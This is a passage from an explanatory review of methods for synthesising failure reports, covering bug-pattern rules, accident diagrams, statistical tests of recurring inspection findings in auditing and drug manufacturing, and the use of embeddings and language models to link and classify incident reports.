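Dependency drift means that outside software libraries have changed and the agent's code no longer works with them. An unhandled exception is an error that the program doesn't catch and that usually crashes it. Shah and colleagues report confidence but not lift. Each lift in the table is the confidence divided by the root cause's share of all root causes. The lifts are approximate because the published root causes add up to 361, not 385.

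The rule linking unhandled exceptions to error propagation failures has the lowest confidence but the highest lift. In these failures, a program loses information about an error as the error passes between components. They make up only 8 per cent of root causes but 42 per cent of those behind unhandled exceptions.

Here too, a rule's confidence depends on its direction. Of 46 structured data errors, 28 (61 per cent) showed up as data and validation errors. But the sample contained 80 data and validation errors, so only 35 per cent of them came from structured data errors. Shah and colleagues offer rules like this as guidance for tracing a symptom back to its fault, and a developer doing that needs the second percentage.

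Some of the rules nearly restate definitions. For example, failures in exception handling tend to produce unhandled exceptions, and 77 per cent of defects in drawing the user interface appear as user interface errors. The same two researchers chose all three labels for each fault and settled disagreements in meetings. The kappas they report measure agreement on selecting and sorting the 40 projects, so they don't show how reliably anyone could tell one root cause from another.

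Shah and colleagues say that their rules show co-occurrence and do not establish causes, although they also describe the rules as patterns of "propagation". Each fault has one type, one symptom and one root cause, with no record of timing, so the rules can't show a failure spreading from component to component. The individual bug reports give better evidence about causes, because a developer who changes some code and sees the fault disappear has tested the cause. The rules only count the results of these tests, which hospital investigators can rarely run.

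### Do failed projects have the same causes as accidents?

In *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, Aloisio and Marais (2020) compared 30 accidents, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, with 33 project failures, such as Google Glass and the delays to the F-35 fighter. They did so because companies seldom publish much about failed projects, while accident investigators publish long reports with recommendations. If accidents and project failures share causes, project managers might be able to use those recommendations.

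Aloisio and Marais extracted 966 findings and divided each into an actor, an action and an object. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, for example, the crew got a worrying result from a pressure test and ran a different test instead of finding out why. The F-35's managers relied on computer simulations that missed flaws in the design. Aloisio and Marais coded both actions as "subjected to inadequate testing", and recorded separately that the first concerned safety testing and the second development testing. They grouped all the actions into 23 causes and counted each cause once per case, however often a report mentioned it.

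Some causes were about equally common in accidents and project failures. Poor supervision appeared in 77 and 76 per cent respectively, and a neglected aspect of the design in 83 and 85 per cent. But the rates for 11 of the 23 causes differed by more than 20 percentage points. Failure to train appeared in 63 per cent of accidents and 12 per cent of project failures. Pressing ahead before the staff, design or requirements had settled appeared in 7 per cent of accidents and 45 per cent of project failures. Aloisio and Marais conclude that the two kinds of failure happen in similar ways, which is true of about half of the causes.

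Even that half is hard to interpret. Aloisio and Marais chose project failures that had causes related to systems engineering, so the selection itself produced some of the resemblance. The differences are uncertain too. The findings on the F-35 came from four newspaper articles and one government report, and Aloisio and Marais acknowledge that accident investigations are generally more thorough. They think other differences are real. For instance, many of the projects failed before there was anything to maintain, so poor maintenance could hardly have caused those failures.

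A colleague checked the coding by recoding seven of the project failures, but none of the accidents, and agreed with the original coding 82 per cent of the time. Aloisio and Marais take this as a good sign that their process is free from bias. But the average cause appeared in only about 30 per cent of project failures, so chance alone would produce about 58 per cent agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.57.

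The data on pairs of causes are more interesting than the ranking. Failure to train and inadequate procedures are tied, each appearing in 19 of the 30 accidents. A third cause, failure to consider human factors (for example, designing equipment without allowing for how people will use it), appeared in 14. If the causes were unrelated, it would appear alongside each of the other two in about nine accidents. It appeared with inadequate procedures in nine but with failure to train in 12, a lift of about 1.35. With only 30 accidents and 253 possible pairs among the 23 causes, chance will produce some lifts this large, but an investigator might still ask whether organisations were relying on training to make up for awkward equipment.

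Aloisio and Marais drew their own network of causes, in which a thicker line between two causes means that a larger share of cases contained both. They did not adjust for how common each cause was, so common causes have thick lines to almost everything, and the diagram largely repeats the ranked list. For example, poor supervision appears with failure to consider human factors in 11 accidents, more than inadequate procedures does, but the pair's lift is only about 1.02 because poor supervision appears in 23 of the 30 accidents.

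Aloisio and Marais also tried to match the causes to recommendations. Only one of the 33 project failures came with any recommendations, so they used the accident reports. A few of these, such as the report on the shuttle Columbia, link each recommendation to a finding. Most list the findings and then the recommendations without connecting them, so Aloisio and Marais inferred the links where they thought they reasonably could. They sorted the recommendations into 16 kinds. One finding could lead to several recommendations, and a recommendation could contain several ideas.

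Aloisio and Marais found no recommendation for 30 per cent of the accident causes. They suggest that the investigators may have lacked the resources to make one, not known how to solve the problem, or not thought it was important enough. Aloisio and Marais may also have missed some matches, since they were often inferring what the investigators meant. The most common kind of recommendation was to identify weak areas, which appeared in 25 of the 30 investigations. They advise organisations to start with the most common recommendations if they don't know what their problems are. But their counts show only what investigators tend to recommend, not which recommendations prevented another failure.

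### Merging accident diagrams

Counting pairs leaves out any explanation investigators gave of how one cause led to another. AcciMaps, the layered accident diagrams described earlier, record these links as lines between factors. To merge several AcciMaps, reviewers list every factor with its level and every line with its start and end. They then rename the factors under a common scheme. "The ferry company cancelled refresher courses" and "drivers had no time in the simulator" might both become "inadequate training". Factors with the same new name and level become one point in the merged network, and each line gets a count of the accidents in which it appeared.

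Merging causes from different studies into one network can create chains that nobody found. For example, if a railway study links budget cuts to inadequate training, and a mining study links inadequate training to a missed gas reading, the merged network has a path from budget cuts to missed gas readings, though neither accident contained it. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by counting complete chains within each accident before merging.

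Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *The big picture on accident causation*, combined 23 AcciMap analyses from peer-reviewed journals. They extracted the contributory factors and the relationships between them, coded them by theme, and built a single network covering many accidents in several industries. The network contains 5,587 contributory factors of 79 types. They conclude that a set of generic factors consistently plays a role in major accidents, whatever the industry. They also found that factors previously associated only with front-line operators are common at several levels of the system. This seems plausible, since Aloisio and Marais also noticed people at all levels of an organisation making similar mistakes, such as keeping poor records.

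The total of 5,587 is surprisingly large, because it averages 243 factors per analysis and a typical AcciMap has about 40. The figure of 40 comes from an earlier review by much the same team, *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019). The largest AcciMap in that review had 71 factors. Of its 20 AcciMap studies, 17 analysed one accident each, and the other three pooled 27, 226 and 1,014 incidents. If the merged network counts a factor once for every incident it occurred in, a few pooled studies could supply most of the 5,587. The two largest pooled studies both concern organised outdoor recreation, such as school canoeing trips. Counting each industry separately, as Cedergren and Petersen did with their three railway boards, would stop one industry from dominating the result.

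Of the 73 studies in the 2019 review, published between January 1990 and July 2018, 20 used AcciMap, 43 used HFACS, six used STAMP-CAST (which looks for failures of control and feedback) and four used FRAM (which looks at how ordinary variations in work combine). Across these methods, Hulme and colleagues found more factors at the lower levels of the system, among equipment, staff and operating processes. The 16 AcciMap studies that they could compare level by level averaged 13.4 factors for physical processes and people's activities, and 3.2 for government. A merged network will therefore contain few government factors, whether because governments contribute less to accidents or because investigators seldom examine their role.

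Researchers in the reviewed studies also treated the links very differently. Twenty-six of the 43 HFACS studies modelled connections between categories, often with statistical tests. Only three of the 20 AcciMap studies were quantitative, and two of those counted how often each link appeared in the incident reports. Most of the other AcciMap studies relied on a single analyst's or team's reading of one accident.

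### Is there one network behind every accident?

If the same network of causes lies behind accidents in every industry, railway operators could learn a great deal from a food poisoning outbreak. Salmon and colleagues state the claim more cautiously in a conference paper, *The war on accidents* (2020), where they write that there "may be a common causal network" regardless of industry.

The published cases are not a random sample, which is one reason for caution. An AcciMap needs a detailed source, and researchers prefer important accidents that already have an official inquiry. The 20 studies in the 2019 review include contaminated drinking water, a bridge collapse, the Black Saturday bushfires in Australia, and the capsizing of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two separate studies analysed the Sewol accident, so a reviewer could count it twice. Similarities between such cases might be typical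 of accidents in general, or only of disasters large enough to have a public inquiry.

The common scheme may also create some of the similarity. In *Something for everyone*, Salmon describes the 79 types as generic and suitable for any industry. Categories that broad will make industries look alike, just as the phrase "subjected to inadequate testing" makes an oil rig crew's error on one night look like a policy in a fighter programme. Reviewers could test this by building the network without one industry's accidents and using it to predict the links between factors in those accidents. If its predictions were no better than ones based only on how often each factor occurs overall, the common network would add nothing to a list of factors ranked by frequency.

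A scheme also has to be reliable before anyone can use it to compare industries. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, tested a scheme designed to help practitioners use AcciMap. Coders were acceptably consistent with their own earlier coding, but they did not agree well enough with one another or with a reference standard. This scheme was different from the 79-type one, but the result shows that researchers cannot assume coders will agree, even when people who know AcciMap well design the categories.

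The links between factors are harder to defend than the factors themselves. A report may contain good evidence that training was poor and that a driver missed a signal, yet only the analyst's judgement connects the two. If 15 analysts draw the same link, that may show only that they share a theory. No one has measured how many fewer signals drivers would miss with better training. Salmon and colleagues themselves say in *The war on accidents* that people apply AcciMap in ways that conflict with the systems thinking behind it. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Complexity theory in accident causation*, used AcciMap on 11 catastrophes and came to doubt the method's capability, and merging more diagrams will not correct a weakness that most of them share.

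Near misses are useful to compare with accidents. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) defines the "common cause hypothesis" as the idea that similar networks of factors may contribute to both. If so, safety staff can learn about accidents from events in which nobody was hurt. But the network then can't explain why some of these events end in accidents and others don't, so Thoroman and colleagues also looked for protective factors. Researchers would also need to map ordinary days on which training was poor and money was short, but no accident or near miss occurred.

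## When does a repeated finding show a systematic failure?

Suppose inspectors visit 40 factories and find that nine keep poor cleaning records. The whole industry may have a problem, but there are other possible explanations. The result may be due to chance. The inspectors may have picked the worst factories, or begun to check cleaning records more closely than they used to. "Poor records" may be such a broad category that inspectors could find them at any factory if they looked hard enough. Or several of the nine reports may rely on the same source, such as one contractor's survey.

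Finding one of these problems doesn't rule out a systematic failure, because an industry can have both. But each leaves different traces in the records, which a reviewer can look for.

### Chance

A reviewer needs a base rate to judge whether nine factories out of 40 is a lot. Suppose that 10 per cent of factories had poor cleaning records in earlier years. We would then expect four out of 40. If the factories are independent of one another, the probability that exactly k of them have the problem is the number of ways to choose k factories from 40, times 0.1^k, times 0.9^(40 − k). Adding this up for every k from 9 to 40 gives a probability of about 1.5 per cent that nine or more would have the problem by chance.

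This is fairly good evidence if somebody had asked about cleaning records before reading the reports. But reviewers usually count every category in the codebook and then notice the highest count. If there are 50 categories, each with a base rate of 10 per cent, chance alone will produce an average of roughly 0.8 false alarms of this size (50 × 0.015). If the categories are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54 per cent.

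The usual correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of categories. A reviewer who will accept a 5 per cent risk overall can then accept only 0.1 per cent for each of the 50 categories, so a category would have to appear at at least 12 of the 40 factories to pass. This test will miss many real problems that appear at only nine or ten. It is often better to check for the suspicious category at 40 other factories. If nine or more of those also have poor cleaning records, the figure of 1.5 per cent applies without correction, because the reviewer is now testing only one category.

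A result that passes this test shows only that the rate was above 10 per cent, not why. The test can also miss a systematic failure that is already included in the base rate. If a tenth of all factories fail in the same way every year because nobody understands the rule, that is a systematic failure, but it would produce about four findings out of 40, the number expected from the base rate.

### Targeted inspection

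Most regulators can't inspect every site, so they sensibly choose those where they expect problems. The share of inspections with a finding is then a poor guide to how common the problem is across the industry. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sites are risky and receive 80 of the year's 100 inspections. Inspectors find a certain problem at 30 per cent of the risky sites they visit and 5 per cent of the others. The problem therefore appears in 25 per cent of inspections, but if the inspected sites are typical of their groups, only about 10 per cent of all sites have it.

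| | Sites | Inspections | Inspections with the finding | Sites per inspection | Estimated sites with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 200 | 80 | 24 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Other | 800 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | | 100 |

The raw rate is 25 per cent, but the true rate is 10 per cent. A reviewer can recover the true rate by weighting each inspection by the number of sites it represents. Inspectors visited 80 of the 200 risky sites, so each of those inspections represents 200 / 80 = 2.5 sites. They visited 20 of the 800 other sites, so each of those inspections represents 800 / 20 = 40 sites. The 24 findings at risky sites therefore represent 60 sites and the single finding elsewhere represents 40, for a total of 100 sites out of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

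Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise because 40 of the 100 sites depend on one finding. If the inspectors had found no problems at the 20 ordinary sites, the estimate would have been 6 per cent, and if they had found two, it would have been 14 per cent. Weighting could not have removed the bias if they had visited no ordinary sites.

Targeting can also create a false trend. If the regulator carried out only half of its inspections at risky sites the next year, the raw rate would fall from 25 to 17.5 per cent even if no site had changed.

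The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, selects some audits for review by risk and others at random. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, its staff choose most audits because they believe the accounts have a heightened risk of serious error. *Letter to the Editors* (2022), in an accounting journal, reports that in 2020 the board selected 37 of the 52 or 53 audits it reviewed at each of the four largest firms based on risk. The remaining 15 or 16 are probably a better guide to a firm's ordinary work, but with so few audits, a single finding changes the rate by more than six percentage points. CFO, a business publication, reports that statisticians have helped the board develop ways to estimate a firm's overall deficiency rate.

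The PCAOB's inspectors also choose which parts of an audit to read, and its *2026 Inspection Procedures* lists "areas of recurring deficiencies" among the things they focus on. This is a good way to find faults, but a finding that was common one year gets more attention the next, and may stay common for that reason alone.

### Changed habits, broad categories and shared sources

A change in what inspectors look for usually causes a jump in findings around a particular date, such as when a regulator issues new guidance or retrains its staff. If the sites had deteriorated, the rise would probably be more gradual, and it would also appear in measures that inspectors don't control, such as product recalls. A reviewer can check how many inspections examined the subject each year, or give old case files to today's inspectors and see whether they find problems that earlier inspectors didn't report.

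To test whether a category is too broad, a reviewer can split it and see whether any of the parts still recurs. "Poor records" might turn out to be two missing signatures, three illegible dates and four factories with no cleaning log at all, and only the last would be worth pursuing. A reviewer can also compare sites that do well on other measures with sites that do badly. If inspectors record a category equally often at both, the reviewer can learn little about either group from it.

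When several reports draw on the same source, reviewers can avoid double counting by tracing each finding back to its original document, site and date, then counting events instead of reports. But nine factories that follow the same faulty manual still count as nine, because each factory has the problem.

After ruling out all these explanations, the reviewer still has to find the lasting feature that makes a failure systematic. To look for one, PCAOB inspectors who find deficiencies in several audits consider the firm's methods and guidance and the possible root causes, as well as how serious and frequent the deficiencies are. Six teams that each forgot a different step may just have been careless. But if all six skipped the same step because the firm's template left it out, the mistake will continue until somebody corrects the template.

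Outsiders seldom see the result of this analysis. American law requires the board to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control out of the public report unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. The public report lists deficiencies in individual audits, and the board warns readers not to conclude from any combination of them that it has found a fault in the firm's system.

### The international survey of audit inspections

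The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) has collected findings from its members since 2012. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions supplied results for its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), drawn from reports issued in roughly the year to June 2025. The survey covers only firms in six global networks: BDO, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. Each regulator reports on at most one annual inspection of each firm, which prevents some double counting.

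IFIAR defines a finding as a significant deficiency in meeting the requirements of auditing standards. A finding about a figure or disclosure in the accounts means the auditor either did not get enough evidence to support its opinion or failed to identify or deal with an accounting error that was, or was likely to be, material. For other subjects, any departure from auditing standards or requirements counts as a finding.

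The main measure is the percentage of inspected audits of listed "public interest entities" (mostly companies on a stock exchange) that had at least one finding. The figures for 2014 to 2019 come from IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2019* (2020), and the figure for 2020 from IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2024* (2025).

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
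|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 43% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 32% | 34% | 35% |

In the 2025 survey, 292 of 836 audits had at least one finding, and those 292 averaged 3.3 findings each. IFIAR calls the rise since 2022 "troubling", and the networks have agreed to aim for 24 per cent by 2027.

The last step, from 34 to 35 per cent, could easily be chance, which would typically move the rate by more than two percentage points with about 800 audits a year. The rise from 26 to 35 per cent is about four times the typical chance difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, that rise is measured from 2022, the lowest year in the series, which makes it look larger. Between 2020 and 2025 the rate hardly changed.

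The selection of audits may explain some of the movement. IFIAR acknowledges that the firms and audits inspected vary from year to year, and that most of its members don't inspect every network's firm annually. According to IFIAR (2021), several regulators delayed or reduced their inspections during the pandemic, and some expected to choose different kinds of audit or subject. This may partly explain the low rates of 2021 and 2022. Changes in which regulators take part probably matter less, because the 30 regulators that reported in each of the last three years supplied 92 per cent of the audits in the latest survey. IFIAR also says that no change in reporting has significantly influenced the results so far.

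Few published series handle denominators as well as this one. For each of 17 themes, the regulators report how many audits they examined on that subject as well as how many had a finding. These are the seven themes with the highest rates in 2025:

| Theme | Audits examined on it | Audits with a finding | Rate in 2025 | Rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting estimates | 498 | 112 | 22% | 16% |
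| Internal control testing | 641 | 88 | 14% | 13% |
| Audit sampling | 420 | 46 | 11% | 11% |
| Audit committee communications | 725 | 79 | 11% | 4% |
| Inventory procedures | 279 | 26 | 9% | 9% |
| Presentation and disclosure | 445 | 41 | 9% | 10% |
| Revenue recognition | 635 | 53 | 8% | 9% |

Inspectors found problems with inventory at a higher rate than with revenue. Twice as many audits had a finding on revenue, but inspectors looked at revenue more than twice as often. Rates also matter when comparing years. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of findings on fraud procedures fell slightly, from 3.7 to 3.5 per cent, although the number of audits with such a finding rose from 17 to 25, because inspectors examined the subject in 714 audits instead of 463.

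The rate of findings about communications with audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's audit) is harder to explain. It rose to 11 per cent after four years at 4 or 5 per cent, far too large a rise to be chance. It seems unlikely that auditors in dozens of countries began to neglect these committees in the same year. One or two regulators may have begun to check the communications more strictly, but a reader can't tell because the published tables don't divide the findings by country.

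A theme's rate also depends on how findings are classified. A finding about how an auditor assessed the risk of fraud in revenue could go under risk assessment, fraud procedures or revenue recognition. IFIAR tells its members to put it under revenue recognition, which makes their figures more consistent, but a theme's rate could change when IFIAR clarifies its instructions.

Accounting estimates are the best candidate for a systematic failure. These are figures that a company's managers have to judge, such as the value of a building or a doubtful loan. Estimates have had the highest rate of findings in each of the last five years. In the more detailed data that some regulators supply, the most common fault in this area is always that the auditor did not properly assess whether the managers' assumptions were reasonable. A narrow fault that recurs for five years in many countries is better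 evidence of a systematic failure than a broad theme. It could come from a lasting feature of auditing, such as a reluctance to challenge the client. But the fault could also recur because "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and an inspector can nearly always ask for one more test of an assumption. Studying the firms' training and templates, as the PCAOB's inspectors do, would help to decide between these explanations.

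The survey is evidence about auditors' work and only indirectly about companies' accounts, so it does not show how many companies published wrong ones. IFIAR warns that a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts are misstated, because they may be right even if the auditor did not check them properly. It has never tried to count misstatements, partly because many of its members have no power to determine whether accounts are wrong.

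### When a common finding suddenly becomes rare

The same explanations apply when findings disappear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) discusses the PCAOB's latest reports on Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. In the inspections of 2022 and 2023, 26 per cent of these firms' audits had serious deficiencies. The rate fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 per cent in 2024 to 5 per cent in 2025.

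With 64 audits inspected at each firm, the post puts the probability that chance produced the overall fall at 1 in 14,000, and the probability for Ernst & Young's fall at 1 in 6,000. Ernst & Young draws attention partly because its fall was so striking, and any of the four firms could have had such a fall. A fair calculation would allow for this, which raises the probability to about 1 in 1,500. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation, but these probabilities don't show whether the fall came from better audits, a change in the inspectors' methods or a more lenient regulator.

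According to the post, leniency is the more likely explanation for the improvement. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. The board had published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but had not explained this much larger one. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, although all four had the same date the year before. Firms can contest findings in a draft report, and the post suggests that some may have done so successfully.

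The suspicion is reasonable, but the dates are weak evidence for it. KPMG's report was one of the first two, and its deficiency rate of 13 per cent was lower than any of the four firms had achieved the year before. Comparing the draft and published reports would be a much better test. If the drafts had a deficiency rate near 20 per cent, most of the improvement happened after the inspectors had finished. The drafts are confidential, but firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, and the post suggests that the committees ask to see them.

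### Did drug manufacturers make the same mistakes for 23 years?

When investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) see something objectionable at a drug factory, they list it on Form 483. Steven Lynn, a consultant and former FDA executive, claims in *A Discourse on Pharmaceutical cGMP FDA Form 483 Trends* that the ten most common observations on these forms have mostly stayed the same for 23 years. He calls them "systemic repeat observations".

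His evidence for the earlier years is thin. He searched the internet for old FDA presentations, and his starting point is a 1999 talk by an official in one district office, San Juan. For 2018 to 2021 he used a commercial database of the forms. He also asked 30 experienced colleagues why the observations were the same and how the industry could solve the problem. They pointed to deep faults at every level of the companies, but in asking the question he had already assumed that the problem was systemic.

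More recent figures support his description. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* gives the leading citations for the 2024 financial year:

- 184 for the procedures of the quality unit, which oversees manufacturing
- 116 for failing to investigate discrepancies
- 109 for missing production procedures
- 109 for laboratory controls without a sound scientific basis

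The FDA official who presented these figures said that the leading citations had stayed mostly the same over the years. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* has the same four provisions at the top of its list. This extends the series, but it isn't independent confirmation, because nearly all such lists ultimately come from the FDA's own forms.

Chance would not keep the same group of items near the top of the ranking for two decades. It might swap two adjacent items with 116 and 109 citations, which is a good reason to ignore the exact order, as Lynn does.

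Broad categories explain the repetition much better. The 1999 list includes "laboratory controls", "records", "equipment" and "procedural deficiencies", and some drug factory probably has trouble with its records or equipment every year. The FDA also supplies the categories. According to its *Inspectional Observations and Citations*, investigators normally choose each citation from a database of standard wordings tied to particular regulations, so the wordings available to them will stay much the same as long as the regulations do. The leading citation covers both a quality unit that has not written adequate procedures and one that has written them but doesn't follow them. These failures need different remedies, and a factory could correct one, commit the other and get the same citation again.

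Targeting can't have created the list if the list was the same before 2005, when the FDA mainly aimed to inspect American sites every two years. Since 2005, according to FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023), the agency has ranked sites by a risk score based partly on their compliance history. This may have helped to keep the list stable by sending investigators back to factories with poor records. The evidence from before 2005 is too weak to be sure that the list was the same then.

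The greatest weakness is the lack of a denominator. A top ten always has ten entries, and it would look the same if every factory halved its failures. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality FY2025* counts 972 quality inspections of drug sites in the 2024 financial year. Dividing the 184 citations by that number gives about 19 per cent, but this may not be the true rate because the two figures may not cover the same inspections. FDA's *Inspection Observations* explains that the citation counts leave out forms that investigators prepared by hand. The counts may also include inspections that are not among the 972.

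The mix of sites inspected also changes. American sites received 44 per cent of the inspections in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2025, and in 2025 they were significantly more likely than the global average to get the worst of the three outcomes. The overall rate could therefore change because investigators went to different places.

Lynn has reasonable evidence that the same broad headings recur, but not that the industry has failed to improve. The FDA's published spreadsheets would allow a better test, because they go back to 2006 and include the yearly number of inspections and forms. A reviewer could take one narrow citation and calculate its rate per inspection for each year. This would be particularly useful for sites that the FDA was inspecting for the first time, since it assigns new sites for inspection whatever their risk score. If the rate at first inspections had stayed level for 20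 years, the cause could hardly be targeting or old offenders, and would probably be something lasting about the industry or the rules.

### Repetition at one site and across many

A list of common observations also can't show whether the same factories keep making the same mistakes. Between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, about 1,200 sites left the FDA's catalogue of drug manufacturers, and about 960 of the 5,953 sites in it at the end had not been there at the start. With that much turnover, the list could stay the same even if no factory repeated a mistake after being cited for it, because new factories could make the same mistakes.

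Suppose that inspectors visit 100 sites three times each and record a certain finding 30 times, a rate of 10 per cent. If every site has a 10 per cent chance of the finding at each visit, about 27 sites will have it at least once and only about three will have it more than once. But the rate would be the same if ten sites had the finding at all three visits and the other 90 never had it. In that case, the regulator should find out what is wrong at the ten sites. If the findings are scattered, it would do better to look at what all the sites share, such as an unclear rule or a common supplier, though unrelated slips could produce the same pattern.

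The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes data for distinguishing findings repeated at one site from findings repeated across the industry. Its *Inspection Findings Search Dashboard* lets users filter findings by site, year, region, significance and "cornerstone", one of seven areas of safety and security. Users can look for repetition at a site by selecting one plant and one cornerstone over several years, or across the industry by selecting one cornerstone and one year for all plants.

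The data are incomplete because the commission withholds the details of security findings, and recent findings can take a while to appear. Each cornerstone is a broad category, so two findings under the same one may have nothing else in common. A reviewer would have to read the linked inspection reports to check. The reviewer would also need to know how much inspection each plant received to turn the counts into rates, since inspectors have more chances to find problems at plants they visit more often.

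Follow-up visits make repetition at one site harder to interpret, because inspectors often return to look for the same fault. In IFIAR's 2025 survey, 44 regulators had a process for deciding whether to reinspect a firm with a similar focus in later years. One firm may therefore get the same finding twice while another with the same fault gets it once because nobody checked again. But a second finding is also more informative than the first. The firm knew about the problem and had time to correct it, so if inspectors find the same specific fault again, the firm either did not act or did not do enough.

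## Can software read the reports reliably?

To find out whether a fault has come back, a reviewer has to compare each new report with what may be thousands of old ones. Software can do part of this work by linking reports of the same event, grouping similar passages, and assigning findings to categories. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is good at linking reports and at assigning simple categories, such as where an accident happened. It is less reliable at identifying causes, which is usually the purpose of a synthesis.

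### Linking reports of the same event

One news report says 54 Amazon workers needed treatment after a machine punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse. Another says a bear repellent accident sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. Both describe the same accident, so they belong to a single entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incident reports. Its editors link such reports by hand.

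Software can compare two texts that share few words by turning each into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds, that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum score of 1. The score is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same positions, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would score 0.

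To link a new report, the software embeds its title and description, calculates the cosine similarity with every recorded incident, and ranks the incidents from most to least similar. An editor can then choose from the top of the list.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested this in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), using an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained the models on three quarters of the data and tested every method on 475 other reports, counting how often the first three suggestions included the right incident.

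| Method | How it compares texts | Right incident in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight | 58% |
| BM25 with T5 | Adds search queries that a language model has written | 70% |
| Two cross-encoders | Read the report and the incident together and score the pair | 51% and 67% |
| Three embedding models | Cosine similarity | 97% to 98% |

The ranking scores published for the best embedding model imply that its first suggestion was right about 95 per cent of the time. When only the title was used, the right incident was among the top three suggestions for 77 per cent of reports.

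These are excellent results, but every test report described an incident already in the database. Many new reports describe new events, and the software will list old incidents for those too. Editors would need to set a minimum similarity below which they treat a report as new. If it is too low, they will file new incidents under old ones, and if it is too high, they will count some incidents twice. The method also ignores structured information such as incident categories and sources. Reports of two crashes involving the same company's driverless cars may well resemble each other more than two reports of one crash do, so it would be sensible to check the date and place as well. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the system with editors at work.

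### Grouping similar passages

Reviewers can use the same embeddings to look for themes without writing a codebook first. They cut the reports into passages, embed each one, and run a clustering program that groups passages with high cosine similarity. Someone then reads each group and names it. An older method, topic modelling, looks for words that tend to occur together. *Unveiling Disparities in Maternity Care* (2024) applied it to 188 of HSIB's maternity investigations to look for differences in care between ethnic groups.

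People describe the same cause in different ways. In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,300 failures in the Microsoft data centres where customers run AI systems. They took ten incidents at a time from a single category of root cause and clustered the users' descriptions by cosine similarity. The ten descriptions fell into about five to eight groups on average. A reviewer who relied on the clusters would have mistaken one large problem for several small ones.

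Clustering can also group reports that have different causes. One user's error message looked like a hardware failure, but the cause was a mismatch between two versions of a driver. Clustering would probably have put this report with the genuine hardware failures. Yang and colleagues conclude that similar meaning is not a reliable sign of a similar cause. Their evidence comes from users who often didn't know the cause, so clustering should work better on investigation reports that state one. Even then, the groups are best treated as suggestions about which reports to read together.

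For the same reason, cosine similarity is a doubtful way to grade a causal explanation. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of several measures of how well four language models analysed 19 radiotherapy incidents. An analysis that reversed cause and effect would use much the same words as a correct one, and might score nearly as well.

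### Assigning categories

To classify reports with a language model, reviewers put the codebook's definitions into a prompt (the written instructions), add one report, and ask for an answer in a fixed form, such as a single digit. They repeat this for every report and compare a sample of the answers with human coding.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers rated each incident separately under five schemes, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus. MIT compared the models' ratings with the consensus, using the agreement between the reviewers' initial ratings as the baseline.

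| Scheme | Ratings per model | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (ten types of harm per incident) | Several at or above the baseline |
| Cause (such as whether the harm was intentional) | 30 | All eight comfortably above it |
| Domain (seven broad kinds of risk) | 10 | Most close to it |
| Subdomain (24 narrower kinds) | 10 | At it or about one incident below |
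| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Well below it; four models worse than chance |

The reviewers' agreement, which was the baseline, was not very high. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable.

The models had trouble telling the EU's levels apart. MIT asked one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning for their ratings, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five schemes.

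This does not show that the revised prompt will work on other incidents, because MIT tested the clarifications on the same ten it used to write them. It also chose the best of many combinations of model and prompt, which will tend to look good partly by luck. MIT recognises the problem and plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

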